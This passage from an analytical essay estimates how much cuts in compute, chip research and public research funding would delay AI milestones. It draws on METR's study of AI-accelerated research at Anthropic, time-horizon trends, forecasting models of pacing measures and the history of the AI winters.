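effective compute added per year = training compute used per year × algorithmic efficiency at the time

The running total determines how capable the company's AI is. A better algorithm makes future training more valuable, but not past training. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to the same idea-production equation as chips.

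Right after the cut, progress slows by the full factor of ten, because the company does a tenth as much training with the same algorithms. It then partly recovers as algorithms improve. The lasting slowdown, N, follows from comparing the two companies at the moments when they reach the same level of ability:

1. The company with less compute adds to its total N times more slowly. It has only a tenth of the training compute, so its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's were at that level. If N is 6, they must be about 1.7 times as efficient.
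2. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, and finding the next one is (10/N)^β times as hard. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
3. It also has less research effort, by a factor of 10^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of research effort to compute.

Multiplying the two effects gives N = 10^ε × (10/N)^β, and solving for N gives:

N = 10^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β))

One combination that produces a sixfold slowdown is an ε of 0.5 and a β of 1.25. Research effort then falls to about a third, and ideas are 1.9 times as hard to find. The slowdown would be only 3.2-fold if algorithmic ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), and it would approach tenfold if they got harder extremely fast.

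The whole exponent is the elasticity of progress to research compute. The central estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.78, since 10^0.78 is about 6, and the interval implies 0.54 to 0.90. This elasticity is higher than a weight for experiments alone should be, because it also covers the compute used to train new models and run AI agents.

The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The other important number, ε, comes from asking AI researchers for their opinions, so the result partly depends on the kind of judgment that Forethought collected. The analysis also treats AI development as one endless training run. In practice, companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the compute, so the slowdown could be somewhat worse than sixfold. For a cut made two years before AI can do all of a company's programming,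 the estimated slowdown is about fivefold, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.70.

Other forecasters use lower figures. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a study of rules for slowing AI development, Gan (2026) assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which means a company needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. He calls the number illustrative and doesn't estimate it from data. In his main scenario, compute grows eightfold over 18 months, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and help from better AI makes it another ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.78, the same compute growth would make research about five times as fast.

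Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival does research 1.9 times as fast, which also implies an elasticity of about 0.5. The table compares these figures. Its middle column covers the point three years into the compute slowdown, when AI companies would have a quarter of the research compute they had expected.

| Elasticity to compute | Progress lost with half the compute | With a quarter | With a tenth |
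|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 13% | 24% | 37% |
| 0.50 (Gan) | 29% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.78 (the tenfold-cut analysis) | 42% | 66% | 83% |

A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems the most reasonable for a leading AI company, with the lower end for one whose researchers still do most of the thinking and the upper end for one where AI does most of it.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic may already be some way towards the upper end. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and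 the use of AI.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public evidence is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the newest of them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

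When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other companies may prepare their models more carefully for these tests. The first explanation would suggest that the earlier figure was too high, and the second that 1.4 is too low. The public data don't settle which is correct.

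Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. A shortage of compute for experiments is the most likely bottleneck, so one would need the removed evidence to choose between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 0.8.

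METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for research does explain much of it. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute for those tests. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

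Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If both inputs grew at the same rate, compute would account for 45 percent of their combined effect, and AI's share would fall from 80 to about 44 percent. The two accounts are compatible, since AI may be the reason Anthropic wanted the compute. But in Tadepalli's account, limiting the compute would have prevented a large part of the speed-up.

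Doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure (she works at METR but took no part in the assessment). Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have increased four to nine times, the square of that speedup. She thinks the increase may now have to be about tenfold, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster.

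That would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report an even larger effect, around twelvefold, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. METR staff guessed in an earlier note (2026) that research would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That implies a weight of 0.55 on labour, the same as Greenblatt's, so these sources agree fairly well on the formula even where they disagree about how much AI helps.

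Suppose AI has increased labour tenfold. Nine tenths of the labour then comes from AI agents, which run on the company's own computers. The next table uses Greenblatt's weights to show what the company would lose in three situations.

| Who does the work | Output lost with half the staff | Output lost with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 32% | 27% |
| AI does nine tenths, and each person can direct only a fixed amount of it | 32% | 47% |
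| AI does nine tenths without direction | 3% | 47% |

Halving the compute now slows research much more, because the company loses half of its AI agents as well as half of its experiments. The effect of halving the staff depends on whether the agents still need people. If every agent needs instructions from a researcher, losing half the researchers leaves half the agents idle. If the agents can work alone, losing those researchers has little effect.

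Anthropic is probably between the last two rows and closer to the middle one. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that if AI can do only some parts of the research, the parts left to people slow down the rest. Losing programmers whose work AI can do would then slow research only a little, while losing the few people who decide which experiments to run could slow it more than it would have before.

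Most companies short of money try hard to keep their researchers. An AI company may have better reason to keep its computers and dismiss staff, except for the people its AI agents can't replace.

### Whether scarcity leads to better methods

All these estimates could be too pessimistic if a shortage of compute makes researchers more inventive. A company with little compute has to think harder about which experiments to run than one with enough to run wasteful ones. DeepSeek's memory-saving design shows that such companies can produce methods that companies with more compute want to copy.

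Forethought's interviews suggest several ways researchers might save compute. They could stop failing experiments early, catch more mistakes before a run begins and test more ideas on small models. They could also work on things that need little compute, such as better instructions for existing models, or software that lets a model use tools and check its own work. One researcher argued that a few experiments produce most of the progress. If a company could tell in advance which ones those were, it could skip most of the others and lose little progress. Another replied that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get at it.

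If scarcity led a company to get twice as much from each unit of compute, in both training and experiments, a tenfold cut would have the effect of a fivefold one. With an elasticity of 0.78, progress would slow by a factor of 3.5 instead of 6. That is a large difference, but the company would have to become twice as efficient as it would have been without the cut.

Scarcity may not make companies that much more inventive. A company that spends $4 billion a year on research compute saves $400 million by using it 10 percent more efficiently, so rich companies also have a strong incentive to look for better methods. Some of the inventiveness of poor companies also comes from moving research effort away from other problems, which then go unsolved. And a company that can't run large experiments will tend to find improvements that work in small models and miss designs, like the Transformer, whose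 advantage grows with model size.

The best evidence on the effects of scarcity is that Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If progress depended only on a company's own research, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean that a company with a tenth of the compute progressed about a third as fast and fell further behind every year.

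But these companies also learn from the leaders, so their position shows how little compute a company needs to follow, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if the leaders lost compute too. In the compute slowdown, every AI company has less than it planned for, and the leaders have nobody further ahead to copy. The methods a company finds under scarcity and those it copies could together make up much of the loss from a cut at that company alone, but for a cut across the whole industry, it would be safer to assume that better methods would make up only a small part.

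## Turning slower progress into later forecast dates

An elasticity gives the speed of progress after a cut. To turn that speed into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how far away the milestone was and how long the cut takes to affect AI.

### A rule for the delay

Suppose progress continues as normal for L years after a cut, then drops to a fraction f of its old speed. A milestone that was T years away still needs T − L years' worth of normal progress when the slowdown starts, and that now takes (T − L) ÷ f years. So:

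delay = (T − L) × (1/f − 1)

If T is smaller than L, AI reaches the milestone before the slowdown starts, so there is no delay. This table uses a lag of two years.

| Milestone normally arrives in | Delay if progress is 20% slower | Delay if progress halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None |
| 3 years | 3 months | 1 year |
| 5 years | 9 months | 3 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 4.5 years | 18 years |

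The delay to a milestone twenty years away is 18 times as long as the delay to one three years away, even though the milestone is less than seven times as distant. This is because cuts in research spending take time to slow progress, and that lag takes up most of the three years before the nearer milestone.

The rule still works if progress is speeding up, as long as the cut slows it by the same fraction at every level of ability. Suppose each year's worth of progress at today's pace makes AI research 50 percent faster. A milestone that needs five years' worth would then arrive in 2.1 years. Halving the speed of research would delay it by another 2.1 years, rather than the five years it would add if progress were steady. A forecaster who expects AI to accelerate its own development should expect shorter delays from the same cut.

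### Time horizons that grow with compute

One way to estimate f uses a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and the AI system usually finishes much faster.

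From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, while AI companies' compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the two trends in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency follows the same idea-production equation as chips, with compute for experiments as the only research effort. In the long run, it grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of that compute.
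3. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of research compute, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to research compute.

Steady growth in both compute and horizons then implies that the horizon is a fixed power of effective compute. The result is:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

The constant c comes from past data. If research compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, which means f is 0.5.

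Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but were trained with the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

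This support is modest because it comes from two model families and 30 data points, most of them converted from scores on other tests, and because rival theories could also explain a straight line. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. If that levelling-off is real, later milestones need even more compute, and a slowdown delays them longer. In a version of the forecasting model that includes the levelling-off, a compute slowdown delays the one-week-task milestone by seven years instead of two.

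Whitfill and colleagues based their main projection on OpenAI's spending plan, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that plan, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. It would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. This delay is longer because the tasks AI can complete with 80 percent reliability are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so they have further to go to reach one month when compute growth slows.

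The model leaves out human and AI researchers. Adding human researchers barely changes the result, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45 percent. Adding AI researchers could change the result completely. If AI agents could find better algorithms without more compute for experiments, AI might improve faster and faster on the same computers, a scenario called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume this can't happen, and say their forecast holds only until it happens. The AI researchers Forethought interviewed expected compute to hold back even a huge AI workforce, which supports that assumption. But they also expected research to go at least twice as fast, which the model rules out.

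### What has happened to horizons since

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

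At that rate, a one-month horizon (about 170 working hours) would arrive around July 2027, or in early 2028 with the old seven-month doubling time. Either date comes before or just as OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so the four-year delay no longer applies to this milestone. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent one, it would reach a month in spring 2028 and might also avoid most of the delay. The projected delays would instead affect harder milestones.

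The faster trend is also a problem for the theory. Horizon growth has nearly doubled, so research compute should be growing nearly twice as fast on the logarithmic scale. But the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with no comparable jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, attributes the faster trend to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This stage started from a small share of compute, so it could grow much faster than the total for a while. The forecast expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share, but the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

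OpenAI's current plans imply only a mild slowdown in compute growth. If the company reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and its chips keep getting more efficient, its computing capacity will grow about 3.4× a year over 2026 and 2027, compared with 4.1× a year over 2024 and 2025. In the model, that would reduce horizon growth by about 15 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have a newer plan for 2028 to 2030, the years that matter most for the projection.

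The horizons themselves are uncertain. In its previous test, METR measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by a little over four months.

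Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the unevenness is a bigger problem for old data than for forecasts about longer tasks.

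### When AI speeds up its own research

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. As AI improves, it automates more of the coding and then more of the decisions about which experiments to run. This speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Compute for experiments remains a separate input and becomes the main limit once AI labour is plentiful.

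Members of the group have used the model to estimate the effects of different restrictions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) examines measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed or adopted.

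| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

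The intelligence explosion is the period when AI improves very quickly because it does the research itself. All these estimates have wide margins of error.

The limit on compute has a much larger effect than the late pretraining run because it continuously reduces nearly everything that drives progress. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research. Reducing that share to 15 percent leaves less than a quarter of the original research compute. With an elasticity of 0.78, progress would be about a third as fast, and the delay rule gives a delay of one year for a milestone that was almost six months away. A milestone that close matches the group's expectation that AI will take over AI research during 2027. If the milestone were five years away, the same limit would delay it by about ten years, as long as the limit stayed in place.

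While Anthropic postpones pretraining, the long first stage of training, researchers can continue experiments and further train existing models, and the postponed run can use any better methods they find. Losing two and a half days in six weeks means progress slows by only about 6 percent during the pause. If all research stopped instead, the delay would be close to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the postponed run.

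During a waiting period, a company continues its research with an older AI system. This slows research only slightly while AI is a minor help, but more as AI takes over the work. Each generation then arrives later and has to wait before it can help build the next, so the total delay can exceed one waiting period. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests combining a waiting period with a compute limit, because the limit slows research at once and the waiting period has a larger effect later.

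The people making these estimates favour slowing AI. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and Larsen and Dean are promoting the limit they analyse. This gives them a reason to find that their own policy works and Anthropic's voluntary measure does little. Still, they report that waiting periods would help, and Larsen and Dean say a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. The model itself is a more serious source of doubt. In November 2026 its developers acknowledged that, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's study of Anthropic.

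### How earlier models treat research spending

Older forecasting models also include research spending, but in different ways, so a forecaster has to change a different part of each.

| Model | Role of research | How to represent a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Indirect: separate trends for training budgets, the price of compute and algorithmic progress | Lower the affected trend by hand |
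| Tom Davidson, 2021 | Each 1 percent added to the total amount of AI research is another chance of success | Reduce the number of new chances |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | Spending on hardware and software research produces better chips and algorithms, and AI gradually takes over the work | Reduce the spending directly |
| *GATE*, 2025 | The model works out how much investment would benefit people most in the long run | Limit investment or raise its cost |

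Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her trends reflect the effects of past research, but her calculation doesn't connect next year's research budget to the price of computing ten years later. A forecaster has to add that link, for example by using the chip formula.

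Davidson's 2021 model needs no estimate of compute. It treats each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a chance to develop AGI. Suppose that total would normally grow 60 percent in a decade, which is about 47 such increases. If research effort were half as large, the total would grow 30 percent, or about 26 increases, so the cut would remove almost half the decade's chances. The model can't show whether losing people matters more than losing compute.

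The investors in *GATE* look ahead and put in more money if AI promises a large return, so an unexplained spending cut wouldn't last. To study a funding crisis, a forecaster has to add a constraint that stops them from investing, such as a limit on borrowing.

### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's latest dates are among the earliest. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at almost everything. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

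| Method or forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
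| Extending AI's effect on productivity, as staff report it | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | About 2029 (median) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, with OpenAI's 2025 compute plan | One-month tasks, half the time | 2033 |

The first four dates don't independently confirm one another, because three of the four methods use evidence from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on that company as the biggest reason for their change of mind. The February date is earlier than their overall view. When they kept only model runs that also matched an estimate of AI's smaller effect in May, the predicted dates moved later.

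Recent errors, however, have mostly been underestimates of progress. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that a model released soon after her forecast had already reached about 12 hours. In November METR measured a horizon of a working week, which is around her 40-hour figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

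Sceptics doubt that these tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about tasks their employees give to AI. At 80 percent success, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates based on the chart are 33 times the OpenAI horizon and 41 times the Google one. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would suggest.

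Other evidence supports this. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the models met the organisation's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

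Part of the gap that Naam found arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than employees who know it well. A task that takes an employee 16 minutes might take a newcomer hours. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend, and METR has warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. But AI research contains a lot of untidy work, so Naam's figures are a good reason not to treat the METR horizon as the length of research project that AI can do.

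The forecast date also depends on the starting point. To get from 16 minutes to one month, the horizon has to become about 640 times as long. That would take until 2029 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and until 2032 if it doubled every seven. Any lasting cut would also cause a longer delay in a forecast that starts from Naam's figure, because more of the progress is still to come.

### Counting the same slowdown twice

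Many forecasts already assume that investment will slow. The 2033 date from Whitfill and colleagues accounts for OpenAI's plan for slower growth, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the horizon trend would weaken. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that economic uncertainty and longer projects will slow compute growth even without a crisis. Adding the full effect of a funding cut to any of these forecasts would count part of the slowdown twice.

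The remedy is to compare the cut with the growth that the forecast assumes:

f = growth after the cut ÷ growth already in the forecast

Both growth rates should be on a logarithmic scale. Suppose research compute has been growing 2.5× a year, but a forecast assumes it will grow only 2× a year. A milestone that the forecast puts four years away needs 16 times today's research compute. In the compute slowdown, compute grows 1.6× a year and takes about six years to reach that level, so f is 0.66 and the milestone arrives about two years later. Comparing the slowdown with the past trend instead of the forecast's assumption would give an f of 0.5 and a delay of four years, twice too long.

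The AI Futures Project's dates exclude major deliberate slowdowns, so a forecaster can add the delay from a new compute limit to them. But adding a separate delay for every input would be double counting, because a loss of investment reduces chip purchases, experiments and training together, and an elasticity to research compute already covers all three.

### Catching up after funding returns

The delay rule assumes a permanent slowdown. If the cut ends after D years and progress returns to its old speed, the milestones after that all arrive late by:

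lasting delay = D × (1 − f)

Three years at half speed leave AI one and a half years behind where it would have been without the cut. To catch up, progress then has to be faster than it would have been otherwise. If it were 20 percent faster, catching up would take seven and a half years.

Whether the delay lasts depends on whether companies make up the lost compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on the level of research compute and takes months or a few years to adjust to it. After three years of the compute slowdown, companies have a quarter of the compute they had planned. If compute then resumes its old growth rate, both compute and AI stay a year and a half behind. If companies also buy the missing computers, the delay eventually disappears.

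Buying them late might even cost less, because at the recent rate of improvement, computing power that costs $30 billion today would cost about $9 billion in three years. One company could catch up this way fairly quickly. But if every company tried at once, chip factories would have to make up several years of missing production on top of normal orders, and their owners might have cancelled the expansions needed to do it.

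Progress is less likely to catch up after the cut in public research spending than after a short fall in AI investment, because lost researchers are harder to replace than computers.

Because AI helps develop better AI, a temporary loss lasts longer than one might expect. If progress depends mostly on how good AI already is, a company that loses six weeks reaches every later level six weeks late, since it must go through the same levels with the same help. It catches up only if something else improved during those weeks, such as its supply of chips.

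### The three cuts in an early and a late forecast

The next table applies the three illustrative cuts, all starting in January 2027, to two invented forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The early forecast resembles the AI Futures Project's view, with some allowance for error. The late one reflects the view that success on tidy tasks is weak evidence of research ability.

| Chance that AI has arrived | Date without a cut | Public cut | Chip-research freeze | Compute slowdown |
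|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast, 10% | April 2027 | None | None | 3 days to 3 months |
| Early forecast, 50% | October 2027 | None | None | 1 to 9 months |
| Early forecast, 90% | January 2031 | None | 1 week | 2 to 4 years |
| Late forecast, 10% | January 2030 | None | Under a week | 1.2 to 3 years |
| Late forecast, 50% | January 2037 | 11 days | 7 months | 4.6 to 5 years |
| Late forecast, 90% | January 2052 | 5 weeks | 2 years | 5 years |

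The public cut slows AI progress after a lag of seven years, by 1 percent from 2034 to 2044. This is the middle estimate of lost chip research, applied to AI as a whole. If having fewer new researchers to hire hurt AI companies more than this, and progress slowed by 2 percent, the longest delay would rise to about ten weeks. In both cases, the slowdown starts too late to affect the early forecast.

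The chip-research freeze takes two years to affect the chips on sale, because companies have already designed most of the chips they will sell before 2029. Better chips account for 15 percent of AI progress in the early forecast. Their share rises to 30 percent in the late forecast, because spending can't keep growing at today's rate for decades. By 2037 chips are years behind schedule, but AI is delayed much less because better algorithms and more spending have continued to improve it. This calculation ignores the possibility that slower chip progress would also hold back algorithms, which would delay AI further.

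The compute slowdown has two estimates. The higher one follows Whitfill and colleagues, so progress halves immediately. The lower one uses an elasticity of 0.65, in the middle of the plausible range, and compares companies at the same level of ability:

speed compared with normal = (compute they have ÷ compute they would normally have at that level)^0.65

These two amounts are equal on the first day, so progress starts at full speed. It then slows towards half speed over several years as compute falls further behind. This gradual slowdown is more realistic for milestones less than a year or two away, because companies keep the computers they already own.

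The calculation for the late forecast also has to avoid counting the same slowdown twice. Research compute growing 2.5× a year would increase more than 9,000-fold in ten years, and forecasters shouldn't take that for granted when predicting AI for 2037. The late forecast therefore already assumes that compute growth halves in January 2032. The compute slowdown brings that halving forward by five years, so the delay can't exceed five years, however late the milestone is. Without the assumed halving in 2032, the 2052 date would move by more than two decades.

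In the early forecast, the compute slowdown delays the median date by less than a year but the 90 percent date by two to four years. The chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027 falls somewhat, and most of the lost probability moves into the following few years. In the late forecast, the slowdown delays even the 10 percent date by more than a year. A cut in AI companies' compute can therefore noticeably delay either forecast, while a cut in chip research mainly affects forecasts that already put advanced AI at least ten years away.

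## Checking the estimate against past funding collapses and researchers' judgments

The delays in the last table come from formulas that nobody has tested on a real collapse in AI funding. AI research lost much of its funding twice in the twentieth century, and those episodes provide a rough check. Another check comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers how much progress the field would have made with fewer people, less money or more expensive computers.

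### Two AI winters

Douglas and Verstyuk date the AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, though some people end the second in 1993.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to assess AI. In his report, published the next year, he concluded that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised. He argued that programs that solved toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search would grow explosively. The council then limited substantial support to two or three universities. Nobody seems to have published reliable totals for British AI spending before and after the report, so the size of the cut is unknown.

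In the United States, DARPA had spent about $3 million a year on computer programs that understand speech. It ended the work in 1976 and did not replace it, although one program, Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words. Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford, later recalled officials talking of cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993, cut its AI spending by about a third in two years. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run the main AI programming language of the time, collapsed in 1987.

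| What lost money | Before | After | When money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British university AI | No reliable total | Support for two or three universities | 1983, with the £350 million Alvey computing programme |
| DARPA speech research | $3 million a year, 1971–1976 | No successor | About 1984 |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing, AI part | About $47 million in 1987 | About $31 million in 1989 | Gradually, in the 1990s |
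| Lisp machines | Perhaps $500 million in total sales by 1988 | Makers failed or shrank | Never |

Lisp machine companies had sold only about 7,000 machines by 1988, at roughly $70,000 each, so the industry's total sales over its lifetime were probably close to half a billion dollars. Accounts of the collapse often treat that figure as the value of an industry that vanished in a year. The collapse also differed from a research cut. Customers left because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less money, and cheaper computers helped AI research in the long run.

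### What stopped and what survived

Robotics research at Edinburgh largely stopped after the Lighthill report. By then, a robot there called Freddy had learned to assemble a toy car from loose parts. Research on neural networks had lost most of its support even earlier, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little the simplest networks could do.

Other work found new funders. American medical research money supported early expert systems, such as MYCIN, which recommended treatments for blood infections. IBM paid for research on statistical methods of speech recognition, which later became standard. Babina and colleagues found a similar partial replacement of funding among university researchers who lost federal grants.

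The history of neural networks gives the best evidence that an AI winter can delay progress. Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers in 1974, but the method became widely known only in 1986. If more people had been working on neural networks, it might have spread sooner.

Research funding couldn't have closed the next gap, though. The present boom began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its creators trained it in about six days on two graphics chips made for video games. A Cray-2, among the fastest computers of the mid-1980s, would have needed about eight years for the same calculation, even at full speed. The training photographs came from a collection that didn't exist until 2009. Neural networks needed cheaper computing, and computing kept getting cheaper during both winters because businesses and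 households were buying computers for other reasons.

### Why the effect of money is hard to isolate

Funders cut spending on AI because its results had disappointed them. If researchers had run out of methods that worked on the computers of the time, progress would have slowed even without the cuts. We therefore can't attribute the slowdown after 1974 to the cuts alone.

Part of the American cut came from the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the Vietnam War for reasons that had little to do with AI's results. From 1970, it required research funded by the Defense Department to have a direct link to a military purpose. This makes the amendment a better natural experiment than the Lighthill report, but it affected many fields at once, and officials were losing patience with AI in the same years.

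The winters don't stand out in Douglas and Verstyuk's long-run data, but this isn't reassuring because the data have only one observation every ten years before 2000, too few to show a winter clearly. The first winter falls between the 1970 and 1980 observations, so a drop that had ended by 1980 would leave no trace. The second winter contains only the 1990 observation.

The inputs can't show an AI winter either, because they cover all American computers and computer scientists, and the calculation assumes that AI's share of the computers never changed. If DARPA stopped funding AI and the same people moved to databases, the inputs would not change.

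The counts of papers and patents also include work from other countries, such as Japan, which started a large AI programme in 1982. Chess is the only other measure that goes back to the second winter, and chess programs improved partly because ordinary computers got faster. In the earlier decades, papers and patents were mostly above what the formula predicts, whereas a harmful winter should have pushed them below it. But Douglas and Verstyuk used recent data to set the weights on people and computers, and they warn that the true weights may have been different in those decades.

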